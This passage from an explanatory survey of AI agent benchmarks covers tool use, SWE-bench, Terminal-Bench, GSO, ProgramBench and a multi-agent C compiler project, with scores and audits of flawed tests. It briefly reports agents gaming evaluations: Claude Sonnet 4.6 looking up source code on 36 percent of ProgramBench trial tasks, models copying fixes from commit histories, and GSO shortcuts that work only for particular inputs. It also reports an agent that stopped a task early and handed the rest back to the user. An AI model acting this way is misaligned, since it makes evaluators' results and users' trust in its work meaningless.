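|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.5 | 94.9 | 92.3 | 75.0 | 72.7 | 72.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.0 | 92.3 | 68.3 | 72.7 | 69.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 95.6 | 98.5 | 75.0 | 70.9 | 69.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.5 | 84.6 | 73.3 | 72.7 | 60.0 |
| gpt-5.4-mini | 76.7 | 67.7 | 45.0 | 47.3 | 43.6 |

Across all 19 models, success fell from 93 percent on single subtasks to 61 percent on chains of 20. The ranking of models on chains of 20 is not very reliable, because it is based on only eleven worlds and all the models' confidence intervals overlap.

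The average also hides how uneven the drop is. In two of the eleven worlds, no model passed the 20-subtask chain in any of its attempts. The grader there checks intermediate steps that the instruction doesn't mention. A scripted reference solution passes, so the chains are solvable, but Wan and colleagues leave open whether they are very hard or badly specified. Without these two worlds, the success rate at length 20 is 74 percent. Two more worlds account for most of the remaining failures, as a regrouping of the published counts shows:

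| Worlds at length 20 | Attempts | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Two that no model passed | 190 | 0 (0%) |
| Two with mostly rejected final answers | 190 | 21 (11%) |
| The other seven | 665 | 615 (92%) |
| All eleven | 1,045 | 636 (61%) |

In seven worlds, models passed chains of 20 about as often as they passed single subtasks on average. In the two worlds with rejected answers, 167 of the 169 failed attempts left the service in the correct state. The agents carried the earlier results through the chain but then submitted an answer with an error, such as a wrong value or a missing field. These failures look more like a problem with particular final answers than a steady effect of chain length.

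Chains were also easier than the single-subtask scores would predict. If each subtask failed independently at its own rate, about 41 percent of attempts at the sound 20-subtask chains would pass, but 74 percent did. Wan and colleagues give two likely reasons: the grader checks only the last subtask and the earlier ones it depends on, and a model that succeeds on the early subtasks in a world tends to succeed on the rest.

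The comparison keeps the world, the tools and the difficulty labels the same, but it does not isolate the effect of carried state. As a chain grows, the agent has to build more of the state itself, but the final subtask also changes, the instruction packs more work into one goal, and the grader may check more steps. Each single subtask also had to be solvable by the weaker model, whereas the assembled chains only had to pass with a scripted solution. To measure the effect of carried state alone, researchers would have to give the agent the same final subtask in the same words twice, once with the earlier results supplied and once without.

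The results by skill also give little evidence that carrying information across calls is the main obstacle. Excluding the chains that no model passed, models succeeded in 92.6 percent of attempts at tasks that mainly test this skill, the highest rate among seven categories. The lowest was 80.5 percent, for tasks in which the agent has to pick the right item among similar ones.

Repeated attempts separated the models more clearly than chain length did. Over the whole benchmark, the models solved 85 to 92 percent of tasks at least once in five attempts, but the share they solved all five times (pass^5) ranged from 42 to 86 percent. The model with the lowest pass^5, gpt-5.4-mini, had a single-attempt success rate of 68.5 percent.

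### Choosing among many tool servers

APIFlow-Bench keeps the set of tools constant, but agents in real use may have to find the right tool among dozens. Many now reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard Anthropic published in 2024. An MCP server is a program that offers the tools of one service, such as a calendar or a code host, in a common format. *MCP-Atlas* (Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,000 tasks for 36 such servers, which offer 220 tools in total.

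In each task, the agent sees 6 to 37 tools, 15 on average, and needs about four of them. The rest are distractors from similar categories. The request never names a tool or a server, and nearly all tasks require at least two servers. A language model grades the final answer against a list of facts it should contain, and the agent passes if the answer scores at least 75 percent. This grading is more lenient than τ-bench's check of the whole database, and it doesn't cover what the agent changed.

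Meta's Muse Spark passed 82.2 percent of the tasks, the highest share among the 20 models in the May 2026 version. Bandi and colleagues used a program to assign a main cause to each failed attempt. The last four columns of the table show the share of each model's failures assigned to each cause.

| Model | Tasks passed | Wrong tool | No tool used | Stopped too early | Combined results wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
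| Muse Spark | 82.2 | 8.9 | 1.8 | 11.4 | 16.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 79.1 | 1.7 | 9.1 | 3.8 | 25.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 78.2 | 11.2 | 1.6 | 42.8 | 7.2 |
| o3 Pro | 44.5 | 6.6 | 40.1 | 17.2 | 4.5 |
| All 20 models | | 9.0 | 10.5 | 18.7 | 12.0 |

Choosing the wrong tool caused 9 percent of the failures. All tool-use problems together, including malformed calls, unused tools and poor recovery from errors, account for 37 percent. In the rest, the agent misunderstood the task, stopped before it had all the facts or misread what it had found. The distractors may still do indirect harm, such as using up an agent's effort. Bandi and colleagues did not run the tasks without them, so the distractors' effect on scores is unknown. The three leading models are too close to rank, because changing the grading model alone moves a score by 2 to 5 points.

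*The Tool Decathlon*, or Toolathlon (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), gives the agent longer lists of tools, 70 on average and at most 128, and checks what the agent changed. This is difficult with real services because testers have to restore the data before every attempt. For this reason, *MCP-AgentBench* (2025) left out servers that store changes. Toolathlon instead uses its own copies of some services, including an email server, an online shop and the course-management system Canvas. In one of its 108 tasks, the agent has to find students' homework in an inbox, run each program and enter a grade in Canvas, grading only the latest version from anyone who submitted twice.

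The best model in October 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5, completed 38.6 percent of these tasks in a single attempt. It solved 51.9 percent at least once in three attempts and 20.4 percent all three times. The leading models' failures more typically involved the amount of data than calls to nonexistent tools, which were rare. One agent had to record the 116 tasks of more than ten developers and entered only 91. Another had to analyse the hit songs of each year of the 1940s but stopped after 1940 and told the user to repeat the steps for the other nine years.

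Tasks that took more steps were not always harder. Li and colleagues sorted the tasks into three equal groups by the average number of steps models took. Models generally did best on the shortest group, but the middle and longest groups were about equally hard, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 scored higher on the longest group than on the middle one.

Each task in both benchmarks comes with a small, preselected set of servers. *TheMCPCompany* (2025) points out that this practice, common in tests of MCP agents, removes much of the problem of finding the right tool. Its test environment has more than 18,000 tools, far too many to describe to a model at once.

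## Fixing an issue in a code repository: SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro

An agent that repairs software may need only one tool, a command line, but it has to find the few relevant lines among thousands of files. SWE-bench (Jimenez et al., 2023) tests this with real problem reports, called issues, from open-source projects on the code-hosting site GitHub. The original collection has 2,294 issues from 12 Python projects, according to the SWE-bench website. In *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), OpenAI released a subset of 500 issues that engineers had checked, and most published scores are for that subset.

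### From the issue to the patch

One of the 500 issues comes from the web framework Django and has the title "ModelBackend.authenticate() shouldn't make a database query when username is None". The function it names checks a username and password at login. If a program calls the function without a username, it still searches the database for a user with no name. The agent receives the text of the issue and the repository as it was before the fix. A successful attempt could go like this:

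1. The agent searches the repository for `class ModelBackend` and finds it in `django/contrib/auth/backends.py`.
2. It reads the function. When no username arrives, the function looks for one under another label, such as an email address. It then queries the database even if it has found nothing.
3. The agent reproduces the fault with a short script that calls the function without a username and counts database queries. The count is one.
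4. It inserts two lines that end the function early, marked here with plus signs:

```
    if username is None:
        username = kwargs.get(UserModel.USERNAME_FIELD)
+   if username is None or password is None:
+       return
    try:
        user = UserModel._default_manager.get_by_natural_key(username)
```

5. It runs the script again, which now counts no queries, and then runs Django's existing login tests.

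The result is a patch, a list of lines to add and remove. The planning depth is lower than for the return in τ-bench, because one command can both find the function and print it. The harder part is understanding the code. Putting the same two lines at the top of the function would also prevent the query, but it would reject valid users whenever a program passes an email address in place of a username.

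The grader then runs two sets of tests. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code. For this issue, one could call the function without a username and check that it makes no queries. Pass-to-pass tests already pass on the old code, and one could log a user in by email address. A patch with the two lines in the wrong place would prevent the query but break the email login, and a single failed test fails the attempt.

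The agent does not know which tests will decide its grade, so it gets feedback from the project's existing tests and any it writes itself. Brand and Denain (2025) explain in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* that the fail-to-pass tests come from the pull request that originally fixed the issue. A pull request is a proposed change that maintainers review before merging it into the code.

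### Human time and success

Engineers also estimated how long each of the 500 fixes would take an experienced colleague who knows the code. The table combines average edit sizes from Brand and Denain with the counts and success rates in Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026). All five models ran in mini-SWE-agent, a simple scaffold that gives them only a command line. The model columns show the percentage of issues solved.

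| Estimated human time | Issues | Average lines changed | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 194 | 5 | 84 | 88 | 93 | 97 | 98 |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 261 | 14 | 65 | 75 | 88 | 95 | 97 |
| 1 to 4 hours | 42 | 50 | 26 | 40 | 74 | 100 | 90 |
| Over 4 hours | 3 | | 33 | 0 | 67 | 100 | 100 |
| All | 500 | | 69.0 | 76.4 | 88.6 | 96.4 | 97.0 |

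For GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, the success rate falls steeply between the first band and the third. The best models show little or no drop. The August 2026 version of DeepSeek V4 Pro solved all 45 issues estimated to take a person more than an hour, but missed a few of the shortest ones. The time a person would need therefore doesn't explain why its remaining failures are hard. The top band is too small to interpret, since a single issue moves the score by 33 points.

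The estimates may be too low. Brand and Denain report that METR had engineers fix six of the issues. Four were estimated to take under 15 minutes but took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Six issues is a small sample, and it is unclear how well the engineers knew the code.

Most of these fixes are small, even if the true times are somewhat longer than estimated. The estimates put 91 percent at less than an hour. About 87 percent are bug fixes, nearly half come from Django, and half date from 2020 or earlier. A high score therefore means an agent can make small, well-described repairs in famous Python projects.

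A model's score also depends on the scaffold. Brand and Denain note that a custom scaffold raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from 62.3 to 70.2 percent. In Vals AI's tests, GPT-5.5 solved 82.6 percent of the issues with mini-SWE-agent and 76.4 percent with Codex, OpenAI's own coding agent.

### Larger edits: SWE-bench Pro

*SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from the data company Scale AI, is meant to test larger changes in less familiar code. Deng, Da and colleagues point out that 161 of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified need a change of only one or two lines, and they leave out edits of that size.

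| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 500 | 1,865 |
| Repositories | 12 open-source | 23 open-source, 18 from start-ups |
| Languages | Python | Python, JavaScript, TypeScript, Go |
| Average edit | about 14 lines | 107 lines in 4.1 files |
| Largest share from one repository | nearly half | about 5 percent |

One task comes from Open Library, a website that aims to have a page for every book. The site looks up missing book details on Amazon, and the agent has to add Google Books as a fallback. The change involves at least four files. One must accept the new source, another must query it when Amazon finds nothing, and two more must merge the results into existing records. If Google returns more than one book for the same ISBN, the program should log a warning and store nothing.

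The agent receives these details in a human-written list of requirements, along with the names of any functions that the tests expect. Without the list and the names, GPT-5's score fell from 25.9 to 8.4 percent and Claude Opus 4.1's from 22.7 to 8.2 percent. Deng and colleagues attribute the drop to tests that reject valid alternative solutions. But some of the drop may occur because the tasks are harder without the requirements, which also settle design questions that a programmer would otherwise have to think through.

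Deng and colleagues chose SWE-bench Pro's repositories to keep solutions out of models' training data. The 731 public tasks and 858 unpublished ones come from projects with copyleft licences, which require anyone who distributes a modified version to share it on the same terms. The researchers expect these licences to discourage companies from training on the code. The other 276 tasks use private code that Scale AI bought from start-ups. Claude Opus 4.1 had the best result on these in 2025, solving 17.8 percent. This was lower than its score on the public tasks, which could be because the code was unfamiliar, the tasks were harder, or both.

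On the public tasks, success fell sharply as the reference solution involved more files. Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 solved more than 10 percent of tasks with ten or more files, while open models solved almost none, but this group has only 20 to 30 tasks. Budgets also affected scores. GPT-5's score of 25.9 percent came from runs limited to 50 turns and two dollars per task, while its score in the main results, which list no spending limit, was 41.8 percent. In 73 percent of its failures under the tighter limits, GPT-5 never submitted a patch. A language model that classified the failures attributed nearly all of these to incorrect tool use. The early scores therefore partly measured how well a model worked with one scaffold under a tight budget.

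Scores have since risen quickly. R&D World (2026) collected these June 2026 figures from the developers' documents, except for GPT-5.5's Verified score, which Vals AI measured.

| Model | Verified | Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 95.5 | 80.3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 95.0 | 80.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 88.6 | 69.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 82.6 | 58.6 |

### Predicting which issues are hard

Pro's edits are longer than Verified's, involve more files and come from different projects, so comparing the two benchmarks doesn't show which difference matters most. Al-Haque and Johnson (2026), in *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?*, examined such features separately across 45,769 tasks from 1,553 repositories. They used an existing dataset in which one model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, attempted each task an average of about five times in the OpenHands scaffold, with up to 100 steps per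 attempt. The model solved half of the tasks every time, a third of them never, and the remaining 18 percent only on some attempts.

Al-Haque and Johnson described each task by 54 properties that don't depend on what an agent does. Some describe the reference edit (such as the number of lines it deletes), some the repository (such as its number of files), and some the grammar of the issue text (such as pronouns per sentence). The researchers fitted a statistical model relating these properties to success on 80 percent of the tasks, then used it to predict whether at least one attempt had succeeded at each of the other 9,154.

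They measured the predictions by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It has a simple interpretation. Pick one solved and one unsolved task at random. AUC is the probability that the solved task has the higher predicted chance of success $\hat{p}$:

$$\text{AUC} = \Pr\big[\hat{p}(\text{solved task}) > \hat{p}(\text{unsolved task})\big]$$

Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The full model reached 0.863, so it ranked about 86 of every 100 such pairs correctly. Al-Haque and Johnson also trained it on parts of the data:

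| Properties used | Number | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Issue text | 27 | 0.599 |
| Repository | 14 | 0.839 |
| Reference edit | 13 | 0.846 |
| Repository and issue text | 41 | 0.839 |
| Reference edit and repository | 27 | 0.861 |
| All | 54 | 0.863 |

The three most informative properties were how many lines the edit deletes, how many separate places it changes and how far apart those places are. Success was less likely as each increased. The next most informative were mostly properties of the repository, such as the number of top-level folders. The task with the highest predicted chance of success, 99.7 percent, needed a compact edit in two places. The task with the lowest, 1.3 percent, needed only a moderate amount of editing, but in a repository with many top-level folders. Al-Haque and Johnson conclude that difficulty depends mainly on how scattered the edit is and how large the repository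 is, although the most informative property, lines deleted, measures an edit's size, not its spread.

The wording of the issue added almost nothing to the predictions overall. It mattered more for tasks with a middling predicted chance of success, where a property of the text was among the five strongest influences in 70 percent of cases, compared with 7 percent for the hardest tenth of tasks. But these properties measure grammar and don't show whether a fact is missing. Deng and colleagues' experiment suggests that missing facts matter a great deal, since the success rate fell by about two thirds when agents weren't given the requirements and function names.

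All the study's attempts come from one model in one scaffold, and an agent that searches a repository differently might have less trouble with many folders. The properties of the edit are known only after somebody has written a solution, so predictions for a new issue have to rely on the repository and the text, which together reached 0.839.

Even that figure may be too optimistic for an unfamiliar project. Al-Haque and Johnson divided the data by task, so most repositories probably appear in both the training and the test data. Fourteen properties are nearly enough to identify a repository, so the statistical model could have learned that the agent does well in one project and badly in another without learning why. The tasks also come from two collections, and if one is easier, properties that distinguish the collections would predict success. Testing the statistical model on repositories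 absent from its training data would help settle this. Other researchers have used language models' ratings of tasks to help predict results across several coding benchmarks.

### Leaked solutions

An agent can also pass a task because it has already seen the answer, sometimes in the issue itself. Al-Haque and Johnson cite two earlier studies, *SWE-bench+* and *UTBoost*, which found that many supposedly solved issues had either leaked solutions or weak tests. Removing those cases cut success rates by more than half. Brand and Denain think a suggested fix in the issue text makes a task easier but no less realistic, because real bug reports often contain one and many projects ask for it.

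Training data is a more serious source of leaks. For *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about each task for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce parts of some tasks or fixes. Given only a task's identifier, Gemini 3 Flash recited details of the issue and the exact change to the code. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the old code word for word. GPT-5.2 recalled the two lines of the login fix described above but put them in the wrong place, before the function looks for an email address.

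Such recall can help a model pass tests that it could not pass by reasoning from the issue. For one Django task, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. The model may have learned this from Django's release notes rather than the benchmark, but the advantage is the same. The audit does not show how many points memory adds to a score.

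OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores in February 2026 and asked other developers to do the same. It recommended Pro's public tasks instead, because when it questioned models about them, it found fewer and milder leaks, and no model could recite a complete fix. But according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing company Artificial Analysis removed Pro from its rankings after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, the records of past changes. If the later fix is still in the files an agent can read, the agent can copy it even when the project is unfamiliar.

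### Tests that are too strict or too weak

Problems with the tests were the other reason for OpenAI's decision. Verified was itself an attempt to fix the original benchmark's tests. Three engineers had independently reviewed each of 1,699 issues, and the 500 that remained were supposed to have clear descriptions and fair tests. In its later audit, OpenAI re-examined 138 of the 500 tasks, which its model o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious problems in 59.4 percent of the 138.

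Some tests require details that are missing from the issue. In a task from the code checker pylint, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`. The issue is a request for type information in diagrams and doesn't name the function, so a working solution with a different function name fails. Other tests check behavior beyond what the issue covers. A task from the mathematics library SymPy describes one fault, but its tests come from a pull request that fixed three.

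The 59.4 percent amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16 percent of the benchmark. OpenAI considered these tasks extremely difficult or impossible, even for the most capable model or person. Yet Claude Opus 5 now fails only 15 of the 500 tasks, so it must have passed at least 67 of the 82. It may have remembered details of the original fixes or become good at guessing what the tests expect, or the engineers may have judged some tasks too harshly. In any case, the difference between 85 and 97 percent is poor evidence that a model is better at repairing software.

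Brand and Denain, who work with the research group Epoch AI, had estimated in 2025 that only 5 to 10 percent of the tasks were faulty, based on 40 issues that the five leading agents had all failed. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*. Anthropic did not follow OpenAI and still reported Verified scores for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June 2026. Vals AI has stopped running the benchmark on new models because the scores are saturated.

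Pro has similar problems. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of its 731 public tasks are broken. Researchers used an automated filter to flag 286 tasks, which software agents then investigated under human supervision. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task separately. The agents' review found 200 broken tasks, and the engineers found 249. The problems included overly strict tests, missing requirements, misleading instructions, and tests so weak that incomplete solutions pass.

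*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* audited 100 randomly chosen tasks, drawing on analysis by Claude, and found that weak tests were the most common problem. One task asks for a way to register on a forum with an invitation and no email address, but every test supplies an email address. Another task has an incorrect test. It requires a program to return "false" when checking whether 3 is absent from a list that doesn't contain it, because the project's developers had made that mistake and only corrected it later.

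Verified can also accept bad patches, because its grader runs only the test files that the original pull request changed. Brand and Denain cite work by Wang and colleagues, who found patches that passed those tests but broke others elsewhere in the project.

OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro after the audit. It now wants experienced developers to write tasks for testing models, because pull requests weren't written as self-contained problems. A pull request's tests check one particular solution, and much of the needed information may be in conversations between contributors. Benchmark designers have also moved to larger tasks. *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* describes several newer benchmarks, including DeepSWE, whose tasks involve adding features that need more code.

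### What maintainers would merge

Even a fair test checks only what the code does, while a project's maintainers also care about how it is written. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 patches by AI agents for 95 Verified issues. The patches came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. The maintainers knew that the patches had passed the tests but not whether a person or a model had written them.

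The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes, which the projects had merged, and accepted only 68 percent. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by this baseline, so a model with 34 percent of its patches accepted gets an adjusted score of 50 percent. Even after this adjustment, roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not be merged. Averaged over the five models, the adjusted score was 24 points below the test score.

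Some rejected patches had poor style or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke code elsewhere or failed to fix the reported problem, so the tests had missed real faults. GPT-5 had more problems with code quality than Anthropic's models. The gap between the two scores seemed to widen over time, but METR considers this evidence weak because the trend depends on the choice of models and projects.

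METR also looked for the opposite error, valid patches that fail the tests. Maintainers reviewed 31 failed patches, covering 27 issues, and found a valid patch for only one issue. This doesn't necessarily contradict OpenAI's finding that many tests reject correct solutions, because the two audits measured different things. OpenAI's engineers chose tasks that o3 often failed and looked for tests that could reject a correct solution, while METR's maintainers judged patches that agents had written and accepted only those good enough to merge. METR's sample of 27 issues is also small enough that the true error rate could be considerably higher.

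The rejected patches may understate agents' ability to write acceptable code, because each agent submitted once, without the comments and revisions a human contributor would normally get. METR expects better instructions to fix many of the problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the rejection rate may be lower for current models. METR recommends treating benchmark scores as one piece of evidence about an agent's usefulness. It also proposes timing how long people and agents take to produce a finished patch, including review and revision. OpenAI has pointed to its benchmark GDPval as another approach, in which experts write private tasks and trained reviewers grade the whole result. This costs much more than running tests.

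## Command-line jobs and whole programs: Terminal-Bench, GSO and ProgramBench

The SWE-bench tasks all end in a patch to an existing project. Other command-line work produces results such as a trained model, a faster library or a complete new program, and some of it takes far longer than a bug fix. Benchmark designers have to define success for such work without the tests from an old pull request.

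### A job in a container: Terminal-Bench

Terminal-Bench is a joint project of Stanford University and the nonprofit Laude Institute. According to *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026), each task consists of an instruction, a container, a set of tests and a reference solution. The container is an isolated environment with its own files and programs, where the agent can type any command. The tests check the final state of the container, according to Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.0*. The reference solution shows that the task is possible.

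Merrill and Shaw replaced the first version of Terminal-Bench partly because some of its tasks were unreliable (*Introducing Terminal-Bench 2.0 and Harbor*, 2025). One task involved downloading a video from YouTube, and YouTube kept changing its defences against automated downloads. Version 2.0 has 89 tasks in 16 categories, from debugging to scientific computing. The designers labelled the tasks easy, medium or hard, according to *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026).

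Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026) shows a task in which the agent trains a text classifier on Yelp reviews with the software library fastText. The model must predict the star rating of at least 62 percent of a hidden set of reviews, and its file must be smaller than 150 megabytes. An attempt could go like this:

1. The agent looks at the data, converts it to the format fastText expects and sets some reviews aside to measure accuracy.
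2. It trains a model on single words. Suppose this model gets 60 percent of the reserved reviews right, which is too few.
3. It adds pairs of neighbouring words, so that the model can tell "not good" from "good". Accuracy rises to 64 percent, but the file is now far too big. By default, fastText reserves two million entries for word pairs, and each entry holds 100 numbers of four bytes, which makes 800 megabytes.
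4. It cuts each entry to 10 numbers, which shrinks this part of the file to 80 megabytes, and trains again.
5. It checks that accuracy is still above 62 percent, saves the model under the required name and confirms its size.

The two requirements conflict because the change that raises accuracy also enlarges the file. The agent can calculate the size in advance, but it has to train a model to find out its accuracy, and each result affects what it should try next. The accuracy it measures is also only an estimate, so a model that gets 62.1 percent of the reserved reviews right could fall just short on the hidden ones.

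The designers chose the tasks in version 2.0 to keep the best models below 50 percent, according to Snorkel AI. By October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 had solved 87.6 percent of the repaired version, 2.1, in Vals AI's tests. Each task took about six minutes and cost about 50 cents. No task in version 2.1 remains unsolved. Some of the improvement since 2025 came from the repairs, which changed 28 of the 89 tasks. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* lists three kinds of fault: outside software had changed, time or computing limits were too tight for valid solutions, or the instructions didn't match the tests.

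In July 2026 the developers released version 3.0, with 74 harder tasks in seven domains. Agents now also produce formal proofs, engineering drawings and music scores. Version 4.0 followed in August with 66 of these tasks. The table shows the percentage of tasks that five models solved in each version. The first two columns of scores come from the announcement of Terminal-Bench 3.0 and the last from Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0*.

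| Model | Version 2.1 | Version 3.0 | Version 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 83.8 | 33.8 | 44.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.9 | 21.1 | 23.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 78.4 | 20.8 | 21.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 75.7 | 14.3 | 17.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 74.6 | 14.6 | 12.4 |

The newer tasks separate these models much better, but some were faulty at first. For version 4.0, the developers removed eight tasks, fixed 19 and gave every task the same eight-hour limit, according to the release notes. Fable 5 had solved about 25 of the 74 tasks before these changes, and its score rose to 44.5 percent after them. Removing the eight tasks would have raised its score only to 38 percent, even if it had failed all of them. The rest of the increase must come from the fixes, the longer time limits, different run settings or chance. Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, leads version 4.0 with 64.8 percent.

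The number of steps an agent takes is a weak indicator of which agent is better. GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 solved almost the same share of the tasks in version 3.0, but Sol took more actions and produced about half as much text.

### Matching an expert's speed-up: GSO

Unlike the fastText task, which sets two fixed thresholds, GSO (Global Software Optimization) sets a threshold that depends on what a human expert achieved. To build *GSO*, Shetty, Jain and colleagues (2025) searched the histories of ten open-source projects for changes that made the code much faster, and turned 102 of them into tasks. The agent gets the code as it was before the change, build instructions and a performance test that times a realistic job. It has to make the code faster without changing its results.

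The grader runs all the performance tests for the task and compares the agent's version with the expert's. If $T_i$ is the time a version takes on test $i$ of $n$, the agent passes when its outputs are correct and

$$\frac{n}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} T_i^{\text{agent}} / T_i^{\text{expert}}} \geq 0.95$$

Suppose a task has one test, which the expert cut from 100 seconds to 10. An agent that reaches 10.5 seconds passes, since 10 divided by 10.5 is just over 0.95. An agent that reaches 11 seconds fails, although it has made the program nine times faster. With several tests, the formula takes the harmonic mean of the speed ratios, so one very fast result can't make up for a slow one. If an agent's code is 1,000 times faster than the expert's on one test but ten times slower on another, the geometric mean is 10, while the harmonic mean is 0.2.

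A numerical target changes the feedback an agent gets. When an agent repairs a bug, a failing test usually keeps failing until the bug is fixed. In GSO, every run of the performance test returns a time, so the agent can tell which of two versions is faster even when neither is fast enough. But the agent isn't given the expert's time, so if it reaches 11 seconds, it sees a large improvement and has no sign that it should continue.

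All six models in the 2025 study matched the expert in fewer than 5 percent of attempts. When Shetty and colleagues checked only correctness, not speed, Claude 4.0 passed in 70 percent of attempts. An unchanged program would presumably pass that check, so Claude seems to have broken something in many of the remaining attempts.

OpenAI's o4-mini did only slightly better when given descriptions of the expert's strategy and the files to change, succeeding in 5.7 percent of single attempts. Finding the slow code was therefore only part of the difficulty. The programming language mattered more than this help. Within ten attempts, o4-mini solved 21 percent of the tasks that needed only Python changes, but 4 percent of those that involved lower-level languages such as C. Agents often avoided low-level code and adjusted compiler settings instead, or added shortcuts that worked only for particular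 inputs.

More steps didn't help much either. The model o4-mini solved 2 percent of the tasks in a single attempt of 400 steps, but solved 9 percent at least once in eight attempts of 50 steps each. These models are well over a year old, so the scores are a poor guide to how current agents perform.

### Rebuilding a program from its behaviour: ProgramBench

*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent a finished program that it can run but not read, along with the user documentation. The agent has to write a new program that behaves the same way, in any programming language. In all the coding tasks described so far, it either starts from existing code or produces something small. The 200 tasks range from small command-line tools to the database SQLite and the video converter FFmpeg. The original programs have a median of 8,635 lines of code, and the largest has 2.7 million.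 *SpecFirst* (2026) reports that 28 of the tasks are labelled easy, 143 medium and 29 hard.

One of the programs is jq, which extracts values from structured data files. Its documentation explains the options, but an agent may also need to know what jq does when a file breaks off in the middle. It can run the original on such a file, note the error message and exit code, and write code that reproduces them. The agent can check any behaviour this way, but it has to think of testing for it. In four models that Yang and colleagues analysed closely, such probing made up 23 to 34 percent of all actions.

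The grader runs tests that the agent never sees, with a median of 770 per program. Another agent wrote them by trying many inputs on the original program and recording the printed output, exit codes and files. The tests don't examine the source code, so a solution can't fail for using the wrong function name, as it can on some SWE-bench tests. On average, the tests run about 80 percent of the original's lines of code, so they can miss some differences in behavior.

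None of the nine models tested at the launch in May 2026 passed every test for any program. The table shows five of them.

| Model | Programs with at least 95% of tests passed | Model calls per program | Cost per program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3.0% | 93 | $3.81 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.5% | 260 | $11.38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.6% | 475 | $27.09 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 94 | $1.51 |
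| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 16 | $0.33 |

Passing all the tests is a strict requirement, since a program that passes 95 percent of 770 tests still fails 38 of them. The limits of 1,000 steps and six hours were rarely the obstacle, because the agent submitted its program before reaching either one in 98 percent of the runs. GPT-5.4 typically wrote almost all of its code in a single step and revised little afterwards.

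Epoch AI released a similar benchmark in June 2026 and reached a more positive conclusion. *MirrorCode* (O'Connell, 2026) reports that AI can rebuild entire programs without access to the source code.

Designing a program requires decisions that repairing one doesn't. In the Django login fix, the existing code already determined the language, the file, the function and the way the program stores users. The agent only had to find the right place for two lines. An agent that rebuilds jq has to decide how to represent the data, which parts of the program should depend on each other and how to pass errors between them. A poor choice may not cause trouble until hours later, when a new feature doesn't fit the design.

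The models wrote much shorter programs than the human originals, with fewer files. Among solutions that passed at least 75 percent of the tests, the median had 1,173 lines in three files, compared with 3,068 lines in 15 files for the originals. The shorter programs aren't necessarily worse, though some of the difference may come from missing features. ProgramBench also doesn't test how easy the programs are to extend, because it ends when the agent submits.

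Yang and colleagues blocked internet access in ProgramBench after a trial that allowed it but prohibited cheating. A panel of language models judged that Claude Sonnet 4.6 had cheated on 36 percent of the tasks in that trial, mostly by looking up the source code. Terminal-Bench 3.0 allows internet access but tells agents not to search for solutions, an instruction its developers call surprisingly effective. Agents may be more tempted to search in ProgramBench, since the complete answer to every task is in a public repository.

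### A C compiler and a web browser

In early 2026 two companies each let a team of agents work for a week or more on one large program. Neither measured how long the same work would take people.

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how Carlini, at Anthropic, had 16 agents write a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a processor can execute. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6 for two weeks without internet access and cost just under $20,000. They wrote 100,000 lines of code in the language Rust. Their compiler can build the Linux operating system for three types of processor and passes 99 percent of most compiler test suites.

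The compiler is not a full replacement for GCC, the established open-source compiler. It still calls GCC for one stage of starting Linux on ordinary PCs, because its own code for that stage took up more than 60 kilobytes and Linux allows only 32. Its assembler and linker, which turn the compiler's output into a runnable file, were still faulty. The programs it produces run less efficiently than those GCC produces with all optimisations switched off, even though Carlini had assigned one agent to improve their efficiency. Towards the end of the project, new features frequently broke old ones. In *The Claude C Compiler*, Willison (2026) relays a review by Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler framework LLVM. Lattner was generally impressed, and thinks that design and stewardship become more important as AI automates the writing of code.

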